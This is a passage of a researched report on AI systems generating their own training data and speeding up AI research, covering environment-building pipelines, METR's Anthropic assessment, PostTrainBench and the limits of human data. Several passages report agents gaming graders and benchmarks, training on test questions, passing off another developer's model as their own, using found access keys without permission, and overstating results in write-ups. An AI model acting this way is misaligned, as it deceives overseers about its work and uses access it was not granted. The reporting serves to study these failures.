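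Other faults were harder to detect, such as ambiguous task descriptions and tests that didn't match the descriptions. An agent that judged the quality of finished tasks agreed with human labels only 79% of the time, so a collection filtered this way would still contain many flawed tasks.

Chen and colleagues also trained a smaller model on successful examples of building environments. It then slightly outperformed Opus 4.5 at the task, succeeding without cheating 78.4% of the time. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train V4.1-Flash to create tasks, with rewards for difficulty and correctness. These are early cases of AI systems getting better at making their own training data, although *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes the model's ability to do so as "far from perfect".

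DeepSeek's newer process divides the work among several agents. The first chooses a starting point in a repository, designs a substantial task and decides how to grade it. Another builds the container and writes the tests and instructions. Several more attempt the task, and an inspector reads their attempts and looks for errors or ways to cheat. A repair agent fixes whatever the inspector finds, and the task goes through the checks again.

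Reflection used a similar cycle for command-line tasks. An agent had ten rounds to build a task that passed every check. A second agent, given a list of known tricks, then tried to get full marks without doing the work. Reflection discarded every task on which the second agent succeeded. Across all subjects, the company started with several million tasks from public collections, suppliers and its own systems, and kept nearly one million.

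People still did a lot of work at both companies. DeepSeek's employees and outside partners supplied records of real work and examples of the model's failures. Reflection had human experts check the AI judges, and it expanded the list of checks when new kinds of flaw appeared. In one batch of tasks, for example, the model was supposed to work with a program without seeing its code, but it could take the program apart. Reflection also continued to buy tasks from suppliers and found these tasks difficult and well made but expensive.

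### Gains outside the training set

The gains on separate tests are large, but most have more than one possible cause.

| System | Test | Before | After | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | 6.8% | 40.2% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the solutions used in training |
| Chen and colleagues, reinforcement learning | SWE-bench Multilingual | about 32% | 42.0% | Practice with the format and tools |
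| *Beam Model Technical Report* | BrowseComp, a web research test | 50.1% | 57.9% | General practice at reasoning |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | DeepSWE, a software test | 54.4% | 74.2% | A new base model |

Reflection's result is the most surprising. The model had imitated some solutions to web search tasks before reinforcement learning began, but between the two scores in the table it practised subjects such as mathematics, science and programming, with no search or browsing tasks. Some of what it learned from them must have helped with web research.

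*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives the clearest evidence that generated environments teach something that other training doesn't. A version of the model trained only on the generated general tasks improved substantially on three tests of using software tools, even though none of the environments in those tests appeared in training. A version trained only on coding and search environments didn't improve on the same tests. So skills carry over between some kinds of task but not others, and a developer may need many kinds of environment to train a generally capable agent.

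DeepSeek makes the strongest claim about how much tasks and environments matter. It used standard training methods for V4.1-Flash, put nearly all its effort into tasks and environments, and credits them with essentially all the gains from post-training. This fits Millidge's view that data explains most recent progress. But V4.1-Flash also has a better pretrained base than the model it replaced, so a fairer comparison is with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose base is roughly equal in ability. V4-Pro scored 62.7% on DeepSWE, and V4.1-Flash scored 11.5 points higher, though some of that gain may come from longer training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that needs no environment, V4.1-Flash gained only one point over the model it replaced, which is what one would expect if the new environments caused most of the improvement in software work.

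### Greenblatt's forecast

In the September 2025 Redwood Research post mentioned earlier, Greenblatt argued against the view that better environments would cause a sudden jump in AI progress. People who held this view thought labs had spent heavily on reinforcement learning but wasted much of that spending on poor tasks. Greenblatt wrote that labs had been acquiring better environments all along, and that this probably already explained a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. He argued that a steady trend consists of many advances that each look large to the people working on them, and that moving more effort into environments would take it from other work that was probably almost as useful. He therefore expected further improvements to keep the trend going without pushing progress above it.

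He similarly expected the effect of AI systems building environments to arrive gradually rather than at a threshold, because they would help people build mediocre environments long before they could build excellent ones for themselves. He guessed that an engineer needs a few days to create a good new class of environment. On that basis, a model would have to complete 24-hour tasks with 80% reliability to do it mostly alone, which he expected in "maybe like 3 years", or around 2028, though he was unsure of these numbers. He accepted that models building their own environments could eventually accelerate progress, but he thought advances in data were less likely than other advances to carry over to much later models.

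The prediction of gradual change has held up well. In early 2025, agents installed software projects and people checked each one. By February 2026, agents were building and testing environments by the hundred thousand, and by September they were also designing tasks and repairing faulty ones. Each step removed some human work, but none looks like a sudden jump.

Greenblatt's three-year estimate was for new classes of environment, with people only making suggestions. It looks too slow for familiar types of software task, since agents already do nearly all the work on each one. At DeepSeek and Reflection, people still designed the production systems and decided what kinds of task to make. Copies of applications were still slow and laborious to build in mid-2026, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. That may be changing. ChinaTalk suggests that environments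 lose value as models improve, because a lab can eventually have a model such as GPT-6 Astra make a similar environment instead of buying one.

It is harder to tell whether better environments have pushed progress above the trend. The speed-up that nostalgebraist found at Anthropic in late 2025, and linked to reinforcement learning, is some evidence against Greenblatt's prediction. But Anthropic may also have used more compute or better training methods, and nobody outside the company can separate their effects from those of better environments. DeepSeek's claim doesn't answer the question either, because a lab could owe all its recent post-training gains to better environments and still be improving no faster than before, as Greenblatt predicted.

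## How much AI already speeds up AI research, and data work in particular

When a lab's models improve faster, outsiders can't tell whether this is caused by better environments, more compute or help from AI. The records that could distinguish these causes are private, but in 2026 Anthropic let METR, the organisation that analysed OpenAI's loss record, examine many of its own. METR's findings concern AI research as a whole. For data work, there are three separate claims, each of which could be true without the next. The first is that AI speeds up the people who do the work, as when an engineer has an agent install a software project and then checks the result. The second is that AI does the work alone, including deciding what data a model needs. The third is that the data AI makes leaves the next model better at making data, which a self-sustaining cycle would require.

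### METR's investigation at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, from mid-August to the end of October, working roughly as many hours as two or three full-time employees. The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

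METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes, in the passages that thezvi quotes, that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Part of the evidence is the capability index that Kaplan used in the comparison with pretraining loss. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate includes the newest unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's document on its Haiku 5.5 model left them out and gave a figure of 1.7.

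The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate was 1.4 when models from all developers were included. Anthropic may also have been improving unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive than it is.

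METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed with one another about AI's share, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without the extra AI help would have been 1.2 times its earlier level, so that help multiplied it by about 1.7. The same share gives a factor of about 1.2 if the pace rose to 1.3 times its earlier level, and about 2.1 if it tripled. These factors measure only the AI help added since the earlier period, when Anthropic's researchers already had some.

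Even the low end is a substantial effect for one year. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi. He also predicted that better environments would keep progress on trend but not push it above trend. That is harder to judge from METR's public estimate, because AI may have sped up Anthropic partly by helping it build environments, and the estimate doesn't divide the effect by type of work.

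METR looked for a shortage of data and saw no evidence that data, algorithms, or compute for training and experiments would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident in this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, and those are the tasks for which a lab can most easily generate problems and graders. A lack of good records at Anthropic of how accountants or managers work might hardly affect the index.

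### What the redactions hide

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say where a finding depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

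Outsiders can check the headline figure more easily than the findings that bear on data. They can run their own tests on Anthropic's public models to get at least a rough check on the rate of improvement, but they can't check the finding about bottlenecks because Anthropic redacted that analysis. METR also saw records of how efficiently Anthropic's models had used compute and data over time, in both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Those records might show how much of the recent progress came from data, but readers of the public report have to trust METR's judgment.

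Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, making the risks worse. That is a reasonable argument for hiding a training method, but a weaker one for leaving the public with Anthropic's own summaries, which had been too cautious on this subject. In August, the company said publicly that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research. By Brinsa's account, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, with a figure above 2 considered plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as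 saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's employees report much larger speed-ups than METR does. In informal Slack polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people voted with little thought and were describing their own work rather than the company's progress.

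Both figures could still be roughly right. Suppose AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor s and leaves the rest as slow as before. If the steps have to happen one after another, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

With s = 12, the overall speed-up is 1.7 if f is about 44%. The remaining 56% could be training runs, waiting for chips, and deciding what to try.

Data work has the same limit. Suppose a team spends eight weeks building environments and four weeks training a model on them, the same length as Reflection's reinforcement-learning run. If agents cut the building to one week, the data work becomes 8 times as fast, but the whole cycle falls from 12 weeks to 5, which is only 2.4 times as fast. The team could instead use the time saved to build more or better environments for each run, and would then get a better model rather than an earlier one.

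Other measures of individual speed-up also have problems. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Under several standard economic models, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that code is no more verbose than it was before 2025 and that each line is as valuable. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

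In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated AI's benefit.

An experiment would be better evidence than a survey, but good experiments are getting harder to run. In August 2025, METR began one to measure how AI tools affected software developers, but later judged the results unreliable (METR, 2026). More and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. If those developers gain the most from the tools, the experiment will underestimate the effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up.

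OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These are only opinions, but compute is so scarce inside a lab that 30% is a lot to give up.

### Research that models lead or do alone

METR's interviews suggested that Anthropic's speed-up comes mainly from AI helping people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. But staff described early signs that this was changing.

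Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking, among other things, how much of the company's research AI performs. It uses a scale designed by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where the AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without a person. At AL4, the AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did at least large parts of the task under close direction in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

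According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic got these figures by collecting about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, then sorting them into 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If that model overrated AI's contribution, the figures would be too high, though the same bias in both February and August couldn't easily produce such a large rise.

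The 26% also doesn't measure a speed-up. If the tasks that Claude leads used to take 26% of the total time and now took none, the formula would give an overall speed-up of only 1.35, and the real gain from those tasks would be smaller because people still supervise them. If AI has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, a good part of the gain must come from the much larger share of work that people and models do together.

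In October, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to how well agents do any particular job, such as building a dataset.

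Choosing what to do next is a different skill from carrying out a set task. In an Anthropic experiment described in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude proposed the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested AI agents on a whole research project. They asked the agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper. That technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The agents could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, achieved 15% and 2% of the human technique's improvement, respectively, and both overstated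 their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the technique.

This is one technique, so it gives only a rough idea of what agents can do. It is also a change to the model recipe, and inventing such changes may be harder for agents than data work. Someone improving a dataset can often read examples, find a fault and remove it, whereas nobody knows in advance what a new training method will look like. Owen and Bye list dataset creation among the things AI can already do, citing DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model. DeepSeek had an earlier version of R1 attempt large numbers of problems and kept about 600,000 good solutions as demonstrations. However, people designed the procedure and chose the problems.

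### Agents that choose or make data

Public contests in training small models provide little evidence about data work. The METR study mentioned earlier found that training time in the NanoGPT speedrun halved about every four or five months between May 2024 and March 2026. But contestants can change only the training approach, not the data. If agents start to set most of the records, that will show that they can improve training recipes, but not whether they can pick better documents.

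Nanochat's leaderboard does allow changes to the training text, and switching to the ClimbMix dataset helped more than Karpathy's automated search for a better recipe. A person made that switch, but Nvidia had built ClimbMix largely by automated search. Its program sorted web text into clusters, trained small models on different mixtures of them, and used the results to predict which mixtures to try next. Much of this kind of data work evidently needs neither a language model to direct it nor a person at each step.

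*PostTrainBench*, which Ben Rank, Hardik Bhatnagar and colleagues published in March 2026, comes closer to testing an agent's judgment about data. The agent receives a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, and ten hours on one H100 chip. It can search the web, collect or generate training examples, and choose any training method. The best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the versions of the same models that their developers post-trained.

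Each side had an advantage in this comparison. The developers had far more than ten hours on one chip, but the agent could aim at a single test, while they were training general assistants. On a test of calling software functions, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one of Google's small Gemma models to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. An agent could therefore already beat a professional team on a narrow target, much as choosing text to match one benchmark raises the score on it. Agents released since March would probably do better overall.

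Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading a model that its developer had already post-trained and submitting it as their own. Others found access keys for commercial models and used them without permission to generate training data. Training on the test is a particular danger when agents prepare data, because it looks much like good work. In both cases, the agent has found examples that closely match the target and the score has gone up. A fair test needs questions that the agent can't find, and a search of the final training set for copies of them.

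*PostTrainBench* also doesn't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the training method, since the agent chooses both. Li and colleagues compared web filters while keeping the training recipe fixed, and their setup would allow a cleaner test. An agent could design a filter, and researchers could use small, cheap training runs to compare the text it selects with text selected by human-designed filters.

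Realistic tests at larger scale cost much more. OpenRSI, a group of academic and industry researchers, is preparing a benchmark that scores agents against the human recipe they start from. One of its sample tasks uses synthetic reinforcement-learning problems in five domains and needs 20,864 H100-hours per run, or about $63,000 at $3 an hour. Letting an agent learn from ten such runs would cost over $600,000.

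The best evidence that AI can do data work without people still comes from production systems, and it covers only individual steps of that work. In the environment-building projects described in the last section, agents handled nearly all the work on each software task, but people still designed the systems and decided what the model should practise.

### Whether AI-made data produces better data makers

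The third claim, that AI-made data makes the next model better at data work, has the least evidence. In the clearest case, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to build environments, and it ended up slightly better at this than Claude Opus 4.5. So AI-made data can improve a model at one part of data work, at least up to the level of a strong existing model. DeepSeek's training of V4.1-Flash to create tasks and the experiments with models that learned to set problems also support the claim, though the benefit was sometimes small.

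All of these trained a model directly to make data. In a broader cycle, a model would have to get better at making data by training on other tasks. For example, practising on generated software tasks would have to make it better at designing new ones. That is plausible, because building an environment takes many of the same programming skills as fixing a bug. But judging whether a task is worth learning from takes different skills, which a model doesn't practise by solving tasks.

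METR's report doesn't settle this either. Better models evidently help Anthropic's staff produce the next ones faster, but they could do so by writing code for experiments, without getting better at making data. A direct test would take one model before and after training on generated tasks and have each version build new environments from the same repositories, with the same budget. Two identical copies of another model would then each train on one set of environments. If the copy trained on the later version's environments did better on tasks that neither version had seen, training on generated tasks would have made the first model better at making data. Repeating the test over several generations would show whether the gain grows, holds steady or fades.

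## What changes when data must be better than human work

A model that keeps getting better at making data will eventually need data better than people can supply. Forethought describes two obstacles that appear then. The first is the "human-quality ceiling". Past gains in data quality drew on skill that already existed in experts and in the things they had built, but above that level AI systems have to make better data from scratch. The second is the "paradigm tax". Models learned older techniques from a mass of tutorials and code, which nobody has yet written for a technique an AI system has just invented.

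### Data above the human-quality ceiling

The ceiling is roughly the best data a developer can easily derive from human expertise or from things people have made. A skilled undergraduate's solution falls below it, and an expert's recording of how to design a machine-learning experiment comes close. Filtering removes text far below the ceiling, and rewriting adds text near it. Labs also pay for material near the ceiling. OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour for one project.

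The ceiling on the quality of human data can be well above the level of any one person. Suppose ten experts can each solve 30% of a set of problems, and their successes are independent. Together they can solve about 97% of the problems, so a developer who collects all their solutions has a better dataset than any of them could have produced alone. A model trained on it might outperform every one of the experts.

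Forethought points out that people already make some data above the ceiling by setting tasks that they can't do but can check. It also accepts that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time. If software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic is some evidence of this, but it is based on tasks that are easy to check, where the ceiling should matter least.

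AlphaZero is the clearest case of a system that generated its own training data above human level. It started from random moves, knew only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017). In chess, it needed about 20 million games against itself to reach that level and about 44 million to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time (*Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, 2025). A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000, so AlphaZero needed roughly 180 times as many games to become superhuman.

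This was possible in chess for two reasons. The rules determine who won, so scoring a game takes almost no computation and doesn't require a judge who plays better than the players. AlphaZero also played against itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was, which kept the task at a useful level of difficulty.

Mathematics has the first of these features when a proof checker is available. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, and Lean checked some of the proofs. A lab can train its next model on those checked proofs, which are demonstrations that no person had been able to supply. But Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem is interesting or whether the proof contains an idea that would help with other problems.

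### Judging research ideas

Some AI research can also be scored exactly and with little compute. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. Each solution runs 200 times to average out noise. Anthropic's Fable model beat the record by 7.6%, though it also found ways to game the measurement. Two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, had mostly made shallow changes, such as cutting training from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75.

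Most research decisions are much more expensive to check. At $3 an hour for an H100 chip, the smallest run in Li and colleagues' experiments with web filters costs about $78. Reflection trained its model on nearly a million tasks, and a million of these small runs would cost $78 million, which a leading lab could afford. But a run with 7 billion parameters costs about $11,100, and a million of those would cost $11 billion, more than half of OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026. A lab could train a model only on the results of small runs, but the model might then learn to favour choices that are wrong at scale, such as strict filters, which work best in small runs.

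A model trained to predict which proposal a lab's researchers would choose learns their mistakes along with their insights. If the lab instead uses its records of past experiments to train the model to predict how each one turned out, the researchers' judgment no longer limits how good the model can be. But the records cover only experiments that somebody thought worth running, and the value of a new idea may not be clear for years.

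Agents currently seem weaker at this kind of judgment than at carrying out experiments. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes tests of agents on two research projects. The agents did the engineering but lacked creativity and judgment, and the original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

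OpenAI's staff gave more detail in November. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that post-training and safety researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers had worked out some solutions with the company's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Staff also thought AI was worse than they were at judging data quality, and agents succeeded at only 29% of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models. One pretraining researcher still felt better than the agents at spotting promising ideas but wasn't at all sure this would last.

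Outside research, developers are trying to train models on work that has no exact check. Paper Instruments' *Ultramarine 1 Flash* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on tasks such as legal chronologies and investment memos, with a reward designed for each task. The trained model scored an average of 4.1 points higher than its base model on six tests of office work, so models can improve without exact checks. But the reward for a memo still depends on a person's or another model's judgment of what makes a memo good, and as the experiments with rubrics showed, a model can learn to get higher scores from the judge while its answers get worse. There is little evidence yet that this method can make a model much better than the best human professionals.

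### The paradigm tax

Today's models learned about the transformer mostly from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases, and relatively little from the paper that introduced it. Forethought argues that models will reach human level at AI research partly because so much of this material exists. These models would be faster and more numerous than human researchers but would still need far more examples than people do to learn something new. Forethought notes that today's language models are trained on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A model could therefore match people at using familiar techniques but lag behind them at using techniques it has just invented.

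People are also at a disadvantage with new techniques, because they have had little time to practise them. Forethought credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the point that AI should eventually be much better than people at learning new paradigms, because thousands of copies can practise in parallel. It is unclear how well models can learn new paradigms before their learning methods improve.

New programming languages offer a way to test this. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) tested four models on Gleam and MoonBit, two languages so new that the models' training data contained almost no code in them. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had 21.5 million Python repositories in July 2025 but only 2,900 for Gleam and 400 for MoonBit. On 227 hard problems, the models solved 59% to 89% in Python and Java, but at most 1% in the new languages.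 The models could clearly program, so they must have lacked knowledge of the new languages.

Further pretraining on code from about 2,400 repositories raised the score to around 15% and helped more than putting documentation or examples in the prompt. That training works best on a base model, which hasn't yet learned to follow instructions. To give the retrained model that ability, the researchers subtracted the original base model's weights from those of its instruction-following version and added the difference to the retrained model. This raised the score above 25%, a big improvement from a small amount of code, but still far below the scores for Python. The models tested included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer ones may learn languages faster.

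#### Learning from self-written text

A lab could have a model write the missing tutorials. The EntiGraph experiment described earlier showed that this can work when training directly on a small collection of texts doesn't. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested how far the approach goes, using 265 long texts and up to 700 million tokens of generated training data. It compared the trained models with retrieval, in which a model looks up relevant passages when asked a question.

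With older methods, including EntiGraph, the gains levelled off before the models matched retrieval. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on an equal mix of generated documents and generated questions with explained answers did better, answering 67% of questions correctly, compared with about 65% for retrieval. Han and colleagues think the model learns facts mainly from the documents and learns how to recall them mainly from the questions. Asking for documents that would help answer particular questions made the text more varied and raised the score to about 68%.

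Larger models needed less generated text. To match retrieval, a model with 14 billion parameters would need about 102 times as much text as the original collection, and one with 1.7 billion would need 813 times as much. Both figures are extrapolated from tests that used at most 88 million tokens on those models.

Suppose the papers, code and notes on a new technique come to a million tokens. If the larger model's ratio of 102 holds for research, that would become about 100 million tokens. A thousand new techniques would need about 100 billion, less than 1% of a 15-trillion-token pretraining run. On these figures, the writing would seem to take little compute, though Forethought calls it "a significant extra cost".

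The quality of the text is a bigger concern. Han and colleagues tested comprehension of stories, medical records and financial reports, but a researcher needs to do much more with a technique than answer questions about it. A model that only partly understands a technique it invented may also write confident tutorials that are wrong. Most new techniques in AI research are programs, so a model can run its examples and discard the ones that fail, but the explanation beside a working example may still be wrong.

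Another method moves knowledge from a model's prompt into its weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a copy of the model with an article in its prompt teaches a copy without it. The student reached 89% accuracy when the teacher's prompt included both the article and the answer to each question, and 75% when it included only the article. A model learning about a new technique it had developed itself would first have to work out those answers.

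#### Learning from context

A model that can learn a new technique from its prompt may not need its weights changed. *CL-bench* (February 2026) tested this with 1,899 tasks that depended on new knowledge supplied in the prompt. The best model at the time, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them.

Models do better when they can also experiment. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that learned an unfamiliar programming language, Cangjie, by exploring its documentation and running test programs. It clearly outperformed both retrieval and training on examples of the language. The method needs good documentation and informative error messages, which a lab could provide for most new training techniques. But an agent that learns this way loses what it learned if it loses its notes. Models don't reliably improve with practice alone, either. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports little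 sign of learning when models repeatedly played the complex board game Earthborne Rangers.

Owen and Bye came closest to testing the paradigm tax on AI research with the two newer models that already knew of the training technique. GPT-6 Astra partly rebuilt it from memory and got the highest score, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. They also gave Fable 5 the full paper. None of the three models matched the paper's result. This fits Forethought's argument, since each model had a description of the technique but little or no wider literature about it. But the experiment did not include an older, well-documented technique of similar difficulty for comparison, so the models may have failed because they were poor at carrying out long projects.

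The tax therefore seems real for models tested so far, and labs have several promising ways to reduce it. A harder problem, raised in one reader's reply to Forethought, is that good research taste has to keep up with a changing field. A system that learns slowly from new results may lose its taste even if it can recite every new technique. None of the experiments with generated text tests for this.

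### Learning jobs one by one

Millidge draws a more pessimistic conclusion from how labs collect data. In the 1980s, engineers built "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their knowledge into rules. Millidge thinks labs are now repeating this on a larger scale, except that experts supply worked examples instead of rules, and a model learns to imitate those examples. In this view, a system that needs experts to cover every skill still lacks the core learning ability that a general intelligence must have. This moved Millidge slightly towards expecting advanced AI later.

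The comparison is only partly right. Expert systems couldn't go beyond their rules, whereas Reflection's model improved at web research without practising it during reinforcement learning. AI systems now also build many of the environments themselves. But skills transfer only between some kinds of task, so Millidge's worry about coverage is still partly justified.

Forethought agrees that today's methods need too many examples to cover the whole economy. It expects AI systems to automate AI research first and then find a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. So it disagrees with Millidge mostly about whether models that learn inefficiently can do the research needed to find such an algorithm.

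Such an algorithm would be developed in a data centre and might not work in a hospital or on a building site. Forethought answers that learning algorithms transfer between fields much better than trained networks do. A network trained on shogi can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, but the same algorithm learned both games. The transformer was designed for text and now also handles images, sound and robot control. Similarly, human brains evolved for hunting and gathering but can learn string theory.

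AlphaZero and the transformer show that an algorithm can work in a new field when data is plentiful. They are weaker evidence for Forethought's argument, which depends on an algorithm that works when data is scarce. AlphaZero had to learn each game from scratch, with exact rules and millions of practice games, and the transformer also learned images and sound from very large datasets. The human brain is the only example of something that can learn new fields from little data, and Forethought admits that it isn't clear how much less data language models now need to learn a skill.

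While developing a learning method on mathematics and code, labs could check whether it also learns World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an awkward government IT system. Forethought thinks this puts labs in a much stronger position than evolution, which was never directed at transfer. However, evolution tested every brain in the physical world, while labs would do most of their testing on computers.

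### Recording people at work

Even an efficient learner needs some examples of each job. Forethought estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience. The arithmetic is right if a year means a working year:

1,000 people × 4/12 of a year ≈ 333 years

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is 600,000 hours of recordings, or about 68 years of continuous video.

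The recordings would include many events that a single worker rarely sees. Something that happens to each worker once in ten years would appear about 33 times. But no recording would follow anyone for longer than four months. One could show a banker approving a loan but not the default three years later, and recordings made from May to August would miss most of the tax season. They would also show what people did but not why, and a learner couldn't ask questions or try things for itself as an apprentice can.

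The estimate also depends on having the better learning algorithm first. If a person takes three years to learn a job, 333 years is about 110 times as much experience. That is plenty for a learner as efficient as a person, but could be far too little for today's methods. Pretraining already gives a model a great deal of information about most jobs, but nobody knows how much more experience it would need.

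Paying for the recordings would be fairly easy. If a lab paid one million people across 1,000 kinds of job $10,000 each, it would cost $10 billion, about half of OpenAI's projected research computing bill for 2026. Getting permission from employers could be harder.

### Why companies might withhold their data

A company's private records and methods may give it an advantage over competitors. If an AI lab trains on them and sells the resulting model to everyone, the advantage disappears. Companies that sell AI to businesses now commonly promise never to train on their customers' data. Staff may also resist recording their work to train a model that will replace them, and privacy law could cause delays in fields such as medicine.

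Forethought thinks most companies will eventually agree to sell their data, because it could be worth far more to an AI lab than to its owner. The lab could offer a company more than its expected future profits, perhaps paid in the lab's own shares. But Forethought gives an example in which a profitable deal fails. Three companies supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each earns $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company now controls the scarce ingredient and takes $4, leaving the other two with $1 between them instead of the $2 they had before.

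An equal split of the $9 would give each company $3, but any one could get $4 by holding out while the others sell. If each expects the others to hold out, nobody sells. A contract that takes effect only when all three have signed would solve the problem in this example, since a company that refused would stay at $1. Real industries have many more companies, which may disagree about what their data is worth.

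A lab could instead train a separate model for each company and promise to use it nowhere else. This protects the company's advantage, but prevents the lab from pooling data across companies. In four months, 50 people doing a job at one company would produce about 17 years of experience, while a pool of 1,000 people would produce 333. The company would need more than six years to match that. Forethought guesses that AI will still learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of an intelligence explosion, because companies that refuse to adopt it will struggle against those that do. That seems more plausible for common jobs in large companies than for specialised work that only a few people do, where the AI would have to learn by following one person around.

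## Whether progress that rests on data could still accelerate itself

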